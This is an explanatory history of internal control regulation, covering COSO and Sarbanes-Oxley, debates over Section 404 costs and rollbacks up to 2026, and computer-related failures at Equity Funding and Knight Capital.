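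- **Monitoring:** checking over time that the other components still work, and repairing them when they don't.

The 1977 objectives are mostly about control activities, and the framework adds the conditions that make them work. McKesson & Robbins had control activities on paper, but a convicted fraudster and his brothers set its control environment. Williams made a similar point in 1980, calling a positive control environment perhaps the most important step towards preventing the abuses that led to the 1977 Act.

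The framework's five components are broad and leave a lot to judgment, but people could use them to sort real failures. *An Empirical Analysis of Internal Control Weaknesses Under SAS No. 78* classifies 213 weaknesses from state audit reports by component. Control activities accounted for around 30 percent and monitoring for around 10 percent. That may mean that monitoring was in better shape, or that auditors notice a missing signature more easily than a lack of regular checking.

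No company had to adopt COSO's framework, but within a few years the accounting profession wrote it into Statement on Auditing Standards No. 78, which required auditors to consider the framework's five components when planning an audit. The frauds of the 1980s had prompted work on the framework, but it became a professional standard without a new scandal.

### Which companies reported by choice

The voluntary approach that the SEC chose in 1980 did lead some companies to report on internal control. Akers found that around 40 percent of the 115 respondents to the 1988 proposal already included a management report on internal control in their annual reports. He thought that more companies were doing so and that the practice was "here to stay".

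The 40 percent figure is probably too high for all listed companies at the start of the 1990s. Companies that write to the SEC about a control rule tend to be large or unusually interested in the subject, and there were only 115 letters, compared with more than 9,000 companies that filed with the SEC in the 1970s. Most of the companies that already reported thought their reports were good enough and opposed parts of the proposal. A voluntary report could be a paragraph about management's responsibilities, with no assessment of whether the controls worked.

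*Internal control reports and financial reporting problems* (McMullen, Raghunandan and Rama, 1996) examined companies that had faced SEC enforcement or had corrected published earnings. The smaller ones were much less likely than small companies in general to have issued a control report beforehand. Preparing a report may make managers fix their controls, or managers with poor controls may prefer not to write about them. The study can't separate these explanations, but either way, voluntary reporting was less common among the small companies whose investors most needed a warning.

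### Why Congress made only banks report

Congress did impose the duty on one industry, banking. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, passed in December 1991, required the management of larger insured banks and savings institutions to report every year on their internal controls over financial reporting. An independent accountant had to attest to management's statement. These requirements were close to the package the SEC had withdrawn in 1980. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, later set the threshold at $500 million in assets.

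The law followed a run of expensive failures. More than a thousand savings and loan associations, which took insured deposits and lent mainly for house purchases, failed between 1986 and 1995, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Commercial bank failures had also exhausted the FDIC's insurance fund by the end of 1991. In April of that year GAO published a review of 39 banks that had failed in 1988 and 1989. It found that serious weaknesses in internal control had contributed to 33 of the failures, and urged Congress to require management reports and auditor attestations. Congress therefore had a defining scandal, official evidence that weak controls had contributed to bank failures, and a remedy that others had been drafting since the 1970s.

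Listed companies outside banking also had scandals, but their losses fell mainly on shareholders and lenders. When an insured bank failed, the government's own fund had to pay the depositors. The 1991 Act also allowed the FDIC to borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury, which put lawmakers in a strong position to attach conditions. It probably helped that federal examiners already inspected banks regularly, so a control report was a modest addition to a familiar system. By contrast, the SEC, as GAO later observed, had traditionally left much of the responsibility for accounting and auditing standards to the private sector and confined itself largely to oversight.

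The timing also removed the objection that had hurt the 1988 proposal. COSO released its framework nine months after the Act passed, and the first reports covered financial years that began in 1993, so bank managers had a published standard for judging their controls. Other listed companies could have used the framework from the same date, but federal law did not require them to report on their controls until Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

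## Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

On 16 October 2001 Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. It had been hiding debts and inflating profits through deals with partnerships managed by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The directors had waived Enron's conflict-of-interest rule for him, which let him act on both sides of a transaction. On 8 November the company restated its accounts back to 1997, removing almost $600 million of profit, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Andersen staff had shredded Enron papers after the SEC began asking questions.

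Congress was slow to respond to Enron. None of the bills the scandal inspired had advanced by the middle of March 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. In early April the SEC announced 49 new accounting investigations, and Xerox and Adelphia, a cable television company, disclosed problems with their earnings. On 24 April the House of Representatives passed a bill from Michael Oxley, a Republican, by 334 votes to 90. The bill created a new body to regulate auditors and banned auditors from selling some consulting services to their clients, but it did little about how companies governed themselves. President Bush and most Republicans favoured it. Maurice Hinchey, a Democrat, later called it "creampuff legislation".

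Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a much broader law. His committee held ten hearings in February and March, but the bill then stalled. CNN (2002) reported that for months it had seemed unlikely to leave committee. The committee approved it on 18 June by 17 votes to 4.

A week later, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. WorldCom paid other phone companies to carry its calls, which is an ordinary running cost, but it recorded part of that cost as investment. A company that spends $100 on running costs must subtract all $100 from that year's profit. If it calls the $100 an investment that will last ten years, it subtracts only $10, so its reported profit is $90 higher. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries, which senior finance staff had ordered without supporting documents.

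The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill on 15 July by 97 to 0. The Dow Jones share index fell 390 points on the day negotiators from the two chambers began to reconcile their bills. On the evening of 24 July they agreed on a text close to the Senate's. The next day the House approved it by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Bush signed it on 30 July, almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy but only five weeks after WorldCom's announcement.

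### Was one scandal enough?

The SEC Historical Society argues that Enron alone produced only a modest response, and that if the scandals had ended there, the Oxley bill would probably have become law. The votes fit this reading, since almost nobody opposed the Senate's version after WorldCom.

Several Republicans backed the stronger bill in the committee vote of 18 June, before anyone outside WorldCom knew about the fraud there, so it already had a chance of passing the Senate in some form. But by then scandals at Xerox and Adelphia had followed Enron's, and three days before the vote a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, a verdict the Supreme Court overturned in 2005. Share prices were falling and congressional elections were due in November.

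Enron was probably enough to get some law passed, since the House had passed a bill with a large majority, but probably not enough to get Sarbanes-Oxley. Because WorldCom did little to change the text, it may have mattered most by making the law harder to oppose. The House and Senate bills both contained a new regulator for auditors, and WorldCom helped determine how strong that regulator would be.

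### Four provisions and where they came from

Section 404 was the most ready-made part of the Act because it revived requirements that the SEC had withdrawn in 1980 and that Congress had imposed on larger banks in 1991. Section 404(a) requires a yearly management report on the controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The SEC's 2003 rules require management to use a recognised framework, and nearly all companies chose COSO's.

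Under Section 404, the company's own staff test whether the clerk at the factory buying pumps actually compares the order, receipt and invoice, and whether a second person releases the money. The auditor then independently tests a sample. If either finds a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a material error could get through, management can't call the controls effective.

**Section 302** requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the controls and have evaluated them, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. The Treadway Commission had called in 1987 for senior executives to sign a report on controls. The certificate was a newer idea. Bush had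 called for something like it in March 2002, and the SEC proposed its own version in June, before the WorldCom scandal broke.

**Independent audit committees** had the longest record, because the New York Stock Exchange had required them since the bribery scandal. Cunningham (2025), a law professor critical of the Act, recalls in the testimony *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that a private committee prompted both main exchanges to tighten their rules in 1999, requiring audit committee members to be independent and understand accounts. The Act made the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and required it to set up a channel for employees' complaints. Enron already had an audit committee of outside directors, chaired by an accounting professor, so independence alone was not enough.

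**The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)** replaced the system of self-regulation that accountants had followed, with some SEC oversight, since the McKesson case. Before 2002, large audit firms reviewed one another's work. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review. The PCAOB registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, writes their auditing standards and punishes violations. The SEC supervises it. A 1978 House bill to create a similar body failed, and the SEC's chairman suggested a weaker one in January 2002.

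In 1997 the SEC and the accounting profession also set up a board to write rules on auditors' independence. It closed in 2001 because the two sides could not agree about auditors who sold consulting to their audit clients. The Act banned much of that consulting the following year. The scandals ended a dispute in which the profession had held out for years, rather than supplying new ideas.

### What it cost

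In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's part of Section 404 would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. An early survey that Cunningham cites found average costs of $7.3 million at larger companies and $1.5 million at smaller ones. The survey included auditors' fees, but they account for only part of the gap.

Some of the excess came from how regulators applied the law. The PCAOB's first standard for auditing controls, in 2004, was so detailed that auditors tested many minor procedures. The board replaced it in 2007 with a standard that let them concentrate on the controls where a serious error was most likely. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a staff study in 2011 found that costs had fallen significantly since the change. Costs remain substantial, and Cunningham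 cites a 2023 survey in which companies spent an average of $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year complying with the Act.

The auditor's opinion is only part of that cost. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 96 companies between 2019 and 2023, some of which outgrew an exemption and had to start obtaining the opinion. Those companies' median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost the exemption and then roughly levelled off. GAO chose the companies at random but warns that the sample is too small to represent all public companies. A 2017 study that the SEC cites estimated the increase at about $100,000 a year.

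Such costs fall more heavily on small companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces older GAO figures in which companies worth less than $75 million paid their auditors 1.14 percent of revenue, against 0.13 percent at companies worth over $1 billion. The smallest companies did not yet have to comply with Section 404 when GAO collected these figures, so the gap mostly reflects the fixed cost of any audit. A new fixed cost would widen it.

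The Act may also have reduced innovation. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee about research they did with Kristen Valentine on companies at an early stage of development, which can be large but are still exploring new products and not yet generating cash. After the Act, these companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. Financial reporting improved at mature companies, but the researchers detected no improvement at early-stage ones. They suggest that compliance took money from research, and that centralised controls suit exploratory work badly. If they are right, an exemption based only on size misses some of the companies that the rule hurts most.

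### Did companies leave the stock market?

Cunningham reports that more than 200 companies delisted or stopped reporting to the SEC between 2003 and 2008, citing the cost of Section 404(b). He also says the number of public companies has fallen from about 6,500 to about 4,000 since the Act, and lists regulatory cost among several causes.

The longer record weakens the case against the Act, because the number of listed companies was already falling before Section 404 existed. It peaked at over 8,000 in 1996 and fell by about 1,500 in the six years before the Act, or roughly 250 a year. The later fall of 2,500 was spread over more than two decades, at less than half that rate. The end of the dot-com boom explains part of the earlier fall, and nobody knows how many companies would have listed without the Act. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC on the subject, points to studies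 that attribute the decline to changes in what institutional investors want and the advantages of being part of a larger company. The growth of private funding also matters, because a company that can raise billions privately has less reason to list at any level of regulation.

The 200 or so companies that cited Section 404(b) as a reason for leaving the market are better evidence, although a company with several reasons to leave may prefer to blame a regulation.

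### Did the accounts improve?

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are the most common measure of the Act's effect. Companies issued 1,788 of them in 2006 and 479 in 2024, according to Cunningham. He concludes that the Act has not materially reduced errors, because restatements remain common and have risen by more than a quarter since 2020. But the 2024 figure is 73 percent below the 2006 peak, while the number of companies reporting to the SEC fell by only about 15 percent between 2004 and 2024.

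Neither number is conclusive. Restatements surged just after the Act, perhaps because auditors testing controls for the first time found old mistakes. If so, the surge was partly a sign of success and the later fall was partly a return to normal. EY (2017) also credits the Act with making restatements less severe, but EY has a financial interest in the Act because it sells the audits.

Comparing companies on either side of a legal threshold gives better evidence. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could put off complying with Section 404. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just below and just above that threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. Those that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously and relied less on estimates that managers can adjust to raise a year's profit. He also found that complying reduced the market value of small companies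 on balance, so investors seem to have thought it cost more than it was worth.

A more recent study examines only the effect of the auditor's opinion. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue under $100 million from Section 404(b). According to the SEC's description of the study, most of these companies stopped buying the opinion, but they did not differ significantly from companies that still had to buy it in the weaknesses management disclosed or the quality of their accounts. This is evidence against the requirement for low-revenue companies. It is weaker evidence about large ones, and because auditors had recently tested many of the exempted companies' controls, any decline in those controls may take longer to appear.

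On the other side, the SEC's 2011 study concluded that auditors' testing had generally exposed weaknesses that management had not disclosed. GAO reviewed 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls, 41 of 56 (73 percent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59 percent) of the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in samples this small, and exempt companies are smaller and tend to have weaker controls anyway.

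Management's own report on its controls seems to have done more than critics expected in 1988, when they predicted boilerplate. In most years since 2014, about two in five companies without an auditor's opinion have reported ineffective controls. These companies evidently don't expect the admission to ruin them, and Cunningham finds little evidence that it lowers the share price.

### Why good controls do not guarantee accurate accounts

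A company with poor controls can still have correct accounts if its staff happen to make no serious mistakes or the auditors catch them, and good controls do not guarantee correct accounts. Controls such as the three-way match work best on large numbers of similar, routine transactions. The errors that led companies to restate in 2024 were mostly in judgments, such as whether a complicated security counts as debt or equity, when to record a sale, or how large a future liability will be. A second signature does not help much if both people misread the accounting rule. Senior managers can also sometimes override a control, as they did at WorldCom.

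The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, checked how well control reports predicted serious restatements from 2013 to 2022. Depending on the year, only 8 to 26 percent of the reports issued before a restatement mentioned an accounting issue behind it. In most years, 50 to 60 percent of the reports issued afterward cited a material weakness, and Cunningham likens such reports to post-mortems.

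This damages the idea of an early warning, but the study understates the value of testing controls because its sample includes only failures. If a company finds a weakness in March and repairs it before any error occurs, it has no restatement and never enters the sample. A fair test would also count the weaknesses that companies fixed in time, but nobody can observe the errors those repairs prevented.

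Cunningham's other complaint is harder to answer. He argues that when auditors have to test controls, companies design the controls to be easy to test, and documentation takes up hours that companies and auditors might have spent on difficult accounting questions.

### Romano's charge and the replies

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, sharply criticized the Act in *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005). She argued that Congress, legislating in an emergency, had adopted measures that existing research had already shown to be ineffective. Federal securities law had until then mostly required companies to disclose information, whereas the Act regulated how they were run. Her main targets were the audit committee rules, the limits on auditors' consulting, the requirement that executives certify financial reports, and the ban on company loans to executives. She wanted to make these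 requirements optional or return corporate governance to the states, and to build safeguards into future emergency laws.

None of the studies Romano reviewed found that companies performed better when their audit committees were more independent. But these committees exist to keep the accounts honest, and an honest committee at Enron would have made the company's results look worse. A fairer test is whether independent committees make misstatements less likely. Romano considered a dozen studies of that question and still judged that the research as a whole did not support the mandate.

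Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the Act unevenly and had not vetted it in the usual way. But he thought critics attacked it so fiercely because it contradicted a view, popular among law professors, that competition between states steadily improves company law. Brown thought that governance had improved, but agreed that nobody yet had definitive figures on costs and benefits.

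John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, argued in 2007 that regulators had applied Section 404 too aggressively, and that the PCAOB should apply it better but it did not need to be repealed. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 research papers and found that the Act had survived almost intact, that informed people surveyed said financial reporting had improved, and that the costs had been substantial, especially for smaller companies, but had declined. According to The D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), many of the critics' dire predictions had not come true, but it was hard to show that the Act had been beneficial overall. One reason is that it applied to nearly every public company at about the same time, which left few similar companies for comparison.

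The criticism that Congress acted hastily applies more to the last five weeks than to the act's content, since people had been arguing about most of the main provisions for years, in some cases since the 1970s. But a proposal can be debated for years without being tested. Congress adopted the control report without a good answer to the cost objection that had helped defeat it in 1980, and early compliance costs suggest that the objection was partly right. A ready-made proposal lets lawmakers act quickly, but they still need to find out why nobody passed it before.

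### How the rule shrank

Larger companies began complying with Section 404 in 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's opinion for smaller ones until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years in 2012, and the SEC exempted companies with low revenue in 2020. Exempt companies still had to publish management's own report. The law professor John Coffee sees this kind of retreat as a normal stage after a crisis.

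Hardly any exempt company buys the auditor's opinion voluntarily. The SEC estimates that up to about 7 percent did between 2005 and 2011, and less than 6 percent in 2024. It takes this as a sign that most companies think the cost exceeds the benefit, but cautions that some benefits, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole, go to people outside the company. A company has no reason to count those when deciding for itself. Making this requirement optional, as Romano suggested for such rules, would probably have had a similar result.

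In June 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether to cut Section 404(b) back further. The House Financial Services Committee's *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) quotes the subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, as saying that many people called the requirement a "double audit". Brad Sherman, a Democrat who had been in Congress in 2002, defended the Act and put investors' losses from Enron and WorldCom at well over $200 billion, but he also saw some sense in raising the size threshold to allow for inflation. The full committee had also voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian struck the provision from the bill.

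In May 2026 the SEC went much further, proposing to require the auditor's opinion only from companies that have had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two years in a row and have reported to the SEC for at least 60 months. The current threshold for its largest category of company is $700 million, and the waiting period is 12 months. About 1,600 companies would no longer need the opinion, roughly 60 percent of those now required to have one. The SEC says the remaining companies would represent 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. It expects the whole package, which also relaxes other disclosures, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year.

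Georgiev objects that many of the newly exempt companies are not small. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, has $144 billion of publicly held shares and already obtains an auditor's opinion on its controls, but it would become exempt because it separated from General Electric only recently. The waiting period would also cover very large newly listed companies. In *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho, 2026), an accountant notes that OpenAI and Anthropic would not need the opinion for 60 months after listing, whereas under current rules they would probably need it by their second annual report.

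The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that audit firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. That is plausible, since 1,600 companies at GAO's median of $219,000 comes to about $350 million, and many of these companies are larger than the ones GAO studied. The firms may still be right about investors, but their self-interest is a reason to rely on the research more than on their comment letters.

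Regulators are loosening other parts of the system as well. In 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping some of the quality control rules it had adopted for audit firms two years earlier. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that one of these required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems. In November the SEC approved an amended standard, which takes effect on 15 December. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) describes another proposal, which would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, the function that uncovered the fraud at WorldCom. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the SEC to reject it.

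## Equity Funding and Knight Capital: failures involving computers

The control rules that Congress passed in 1977 and 2002 mostly assume that people do the work and can explain it to an auditor. In the Equity Funding fraud, exposed in 1973, staff used a computer to produce records that would otherwise have required many clerks. At the brokerage Knight Capital in 2012, a computer bought and sold shares for 45 minutes while staff tried to work out why.

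### Equity Funding's invented policies

Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold mutual funds and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, borrow $400 against them and spend the loan on the first year's insurance premium, hoping the shares would gain more than the interest on the loan. Equity Funding earned commissions on the sales and counted the customers' loans among its assets.

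The Equity Funding fraud began as early as 1964 and for years did not involve a computer. Grosman, who ran the audit after the collapse, recalls in *How to audit a known fraud* (1976) that the culprits made one false accounting entry a month or a quarter, which inflated both the commissions earned and the money customers owed. Grosman considered it an ordinary securities fraud meant to push up the share price.

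In 1969 the company started inventing life insurance policies as well. Its insurance subsidiary routinely passed risks on to other insurers, called reinsurers, who paid for the business because they expected years of premiums. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), the subsidiary received cash worth about 80 percent of each policy's first premium. A fake policy with a $100 premium therefore brought in $80 at once. A year later, the subsidiary owed the reinsurer the next $100 and had no customer to collect it from. To raise the money, it had to invent policies with premiums of $125. If none of the fake policies lapsed, it would owe $225 the year after and need another $281 of fake premiums.

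By the end of 1972 the subsidiary's books showed $3.2 billion of life insurance, of which $2.1 billion did not exist. Staff used the computer to make the records of tens of thousands of imaginary customers look right. They rewrote the subsidiary's journals and policy files for 1972, spreading the fake sales across the year so that no single month looked odd. They marked the fake policies with special billing codes or department numbers so that these would not disrupt the real business, and they recorded a plausible number of deaths and cancellations. If the auditors asked to see the file on a fake policy, employees forged the application and the medical report.

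For the 1972 audit, Equity Funding's staff printed a list that repeated genuine loans until the total matched the accounts. They hid the repetition by leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. When the auditors wanted to write to a borrower whose loan was a repeat, the company addressed the letter to an employee or a friend, who confirmed the debt. To support $24 million of imaginary bonds, the conspirators rented an address in Chicago under a name very close to that of a real bank. The auditors forgot to post their letter to the "bank", and when it didn't arrive for several days, the conspirators feared that the post office had taken it to the real one.

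Audit confirmation letters had been a standard check since the McKesson case, but they work only if the auditor controls the address. At Equity Funding, the auditors let the client prepare the letters.

Former employees exposed the fraud. Ronald Secrist described it to New York's insurance department on 7 March 1973, and others talked to a securities analyst and the Wall Street Journal. The SEC suspended trading in the shares on 28 March, five days after a reporter alerted it, Garrett (1973) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*. Two days later, state insurance examiners working at the company's offices had still not found any bogus policies. The company was bankrupt within another week. Fortune's *Those daring young con men of Equity Funding* (2025) puts investors' losses at $300 million and says the case was a leading contender for the byword for corporate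 fraud before Enron.

### What the accountants concluded

Many auditors in the 1970s still worked "around the computer", as they had in the 1950s. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control*, a 1977 issue of the data processing newsletter EDP Analyzer, describes internal auditors who checked some of the output but never tested the controls inside the programs. That is risky when the client decides what to print. On the day Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy, its ledger showed about $108 million of customer loans, but the loans in its computer file added up to $43 million. An auditor who had totalled a complete file instead of accepting a printed list would probably have noticed that the file was missing more than half of the loan balance.

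In May 1973 the AICPA set up a special committee to decide whether the Equity Funding fraud called for changes to auditing standards. The committee reported in 1975 that the standards mostly did not need to change, because customary procedures, properly applied, would have given a reasonable chance of catching the fraud. It preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" to the popular "computer fraud", because people had made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to hide them. It recommended no new standards for auditing computer records, but suggested that the institute consider when auditors should write to policyholders. It left deals between related companies to another committee that was already studying them.

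There is a good case for this conclusion. The false loan list would not have fooled the auditors if they had insisted on names and full account numbers, and the fraud had been going on for several years before the computer played much part in it. Grosman, who took no part in the original audit, also thought people had exaggerated the computer's role.

But the committee deliberately did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done, so it could only say what a competent audit would have found. It also accepted that an auditor who relied on a client's programs needed the training to test them, and many auditors at the time lacked it. The profession was judging its own standards while lawsuits were under way, and in May 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved. It suited the rest of the profession to find that the standards were fine and that particular people had failed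 to follow them.

The committee also found that Equity Funding had let people outside the computer department use its machines, programs and files. Letting the same people invent transactions and alter the records is a basic failure of segregation of duties. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which would require companies to keep adequate controls, was still four years away.

### Computer auditing changed anyway

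By the time the committee reported, the AICPA had already issued a standard, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), on how electronic data processing affected an auditor's review of a client's controls. It followed this with guidelines, *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977). In the same year the Institute of Internal Auditors published a large study of how leading companies controlled their systems, for which IBM paid $500,000. Singleton and Flesher (2003), in *A 25‐year retrospective on the IIA’s SAC projects*, call the study one of the major attempts to codify the subject after two decades of auditors struggling to find guidance.

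There is little evidence that the scandal caused all of this. Touche Ross' manual *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973) carries a 1972 copyright, so work on it had begun before anybody outside Equity Funding knew about the fraud. The internal auditors started their study because members of two committees believed that the profession was auditing computers badly, and they left out computer crime because other people were already covering it. Equity Funding may well have made managers more willing to listen, but it did not become a defining scandal for computer auditing as McKesson did for stock counts, and the committee's report gave rule-makers a reason not to treat it as one.

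EDP Analyzer argued that managers would probably not care much about computer controls until somebody reported substantial losses, and that companies with such losses preferred to keep quiet. Government was an exception, because GAO published what it found. Federal computers were issuing more than 1.7 billion cheques, bills, payment authorisations, supply requests and similar documents a year, worth about $44 billion, without anyone checking whether they were correct.

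One Veterans Administration system filled in missing data with standard values and overpaid trainees by about $700,000. An army system ordered goods from distant depots without checking whether a nearer one had them, which cost roughly $900,000 a year in transport. In 30 of 32 cases, the programs used incomplete, unsuitable or wrong criteria to make decisions. The specialists GAO surveyed recommended an independent review before a system went live, another soon afterwards, and regular monitoring from then on.

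These programs were much closer to AI agents than anything at Equity Funding, because they made financial decisions without a person checking each one. They caused a series of modest losses but drew far less publicity than the Equity Funding scandal did in 1973.

### A trading rule drafted before the Flash Crash

By 2009 computers were sending orders to American stock exchanges at rates that could exceed 1,000 a second. Only brokers may be members of an exchange, but some let customers use their identification codes to send orders straight to the market. Traders called this "naked" access when the broker's systems did not check the orders. The SEC (2010) cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 percent of daily share trading. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, compared it to lending your car keys to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone.

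On 13 January 2010 the SEC voted to propose a rule requiring risk controls for brokers with market access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) lists several trading errors as reasons for the rule. In Tokyo in December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In September 2008 faulty orders briefly cut Google's share price by 93 percent. Nine days before the vote, mistaken trades pushed shares in the chip designer Rambus down by about 35 percent.

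The SEC also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if no one noticed for two minutes.

Exchanges had taken some steps before the SEC proposed its federal rule. The New York Stock Exchange had issued mostly advisory guidance. Nasdaq had filed its own rule in 2008, which the SEC approved on the day it proposed the federal one. Nasdaq then put off applying its rule for most of a year.

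The federal rule went further, requiring every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically blocked an order before it reached the market if it exceeded a set credit or capital limit or looked like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker had to run these controls itself. It had to review them at least once a year, and its chief executive had to certify them, a duty similar to executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

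On 6 May 2010, while the SEC was still considering the proposal, American share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. After months of investigation, officials traced this "Flash Crash" to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements tied to the future level of a share index) and used an algorithm to do it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading made it sell faster, and its own selling could add to the volume.

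The SEC adopted its rule on 3 November 2010. The final release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, closely follows the proposal of the same title. It calls the crash a "striking example" of how fast markets can move. But the rule probably wouldn't have stopped the crash. The trader intended to sell, so the orders weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense, and the rule covers securities, not futures, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises.

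The actual response to the crash was the circuit breaker for individual shares, which automatically pauses trading after a sharp price move. The SEC and the exchanges had these breakers in place within about six weeks, and on 16 June a mistaken order in Washington Post shares triggered one.

The market access rule is therefore a fairly clear example of a control that regulators drafted before the big failure. It still followed failures, but they were small and unknown to most of the public, and the SEC extrapolated from them with a page of arithmetic. The SEC already had the legal power to write the rule without going to Congress, and the industry mostly supported it, two advantages that reformers of internal control often lacked. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aim.

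### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Brokers had to comply with most of the new rule from 14 July 2011, and with all of it from the end of November. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at the firm in the summer of 2012.

Part of Knight's business ran through an order router, a program that split a customer's order (the parent) into smaller ones (the children) to send to exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 each. A counter tracked how many shares the router had bought, so that it would stop at 1,000.

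The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to a different place in the code, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest the feature because it was no longer in use.

In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange got permission for a new programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight had to change its router to take part. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch, or flag, that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight did not require a second person to do so.

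From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, and the router kept sending child orders because it did not detect when it had bought or sold enough. It generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Senior staff could see a huge position building, but they did not know where it came from.

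The technology team tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which left those servers running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight bought and sold 397 million shares. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. In 37 stocks, prices moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

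### The controls that Knight lacked

The rule required Knight to block orders that would take the whole firm past a set limit. Knight had limits but had not connected them to the router. The shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, and the firm's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that figure. The main monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, raised no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much, so the firm knew how to build one.

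The rule also required controls to catch mistaken or duplicate orders. Knight checked orders going into the router but did not compare them with the orders coming out. Even a crude comparison would have caught a program that had turned 212 orders into millions. Staff also had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the software release could have prevented the event.

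Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls for gaps, but it missed them and decided that the controls were good enough. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router itself went wrong. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate which, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

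Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether another program might send mistaken orders for some other reason.

Knight had already merged with another trading company when it agreed, in October 2013, to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had cost, so it can't have given Knight much more reason to be careful.

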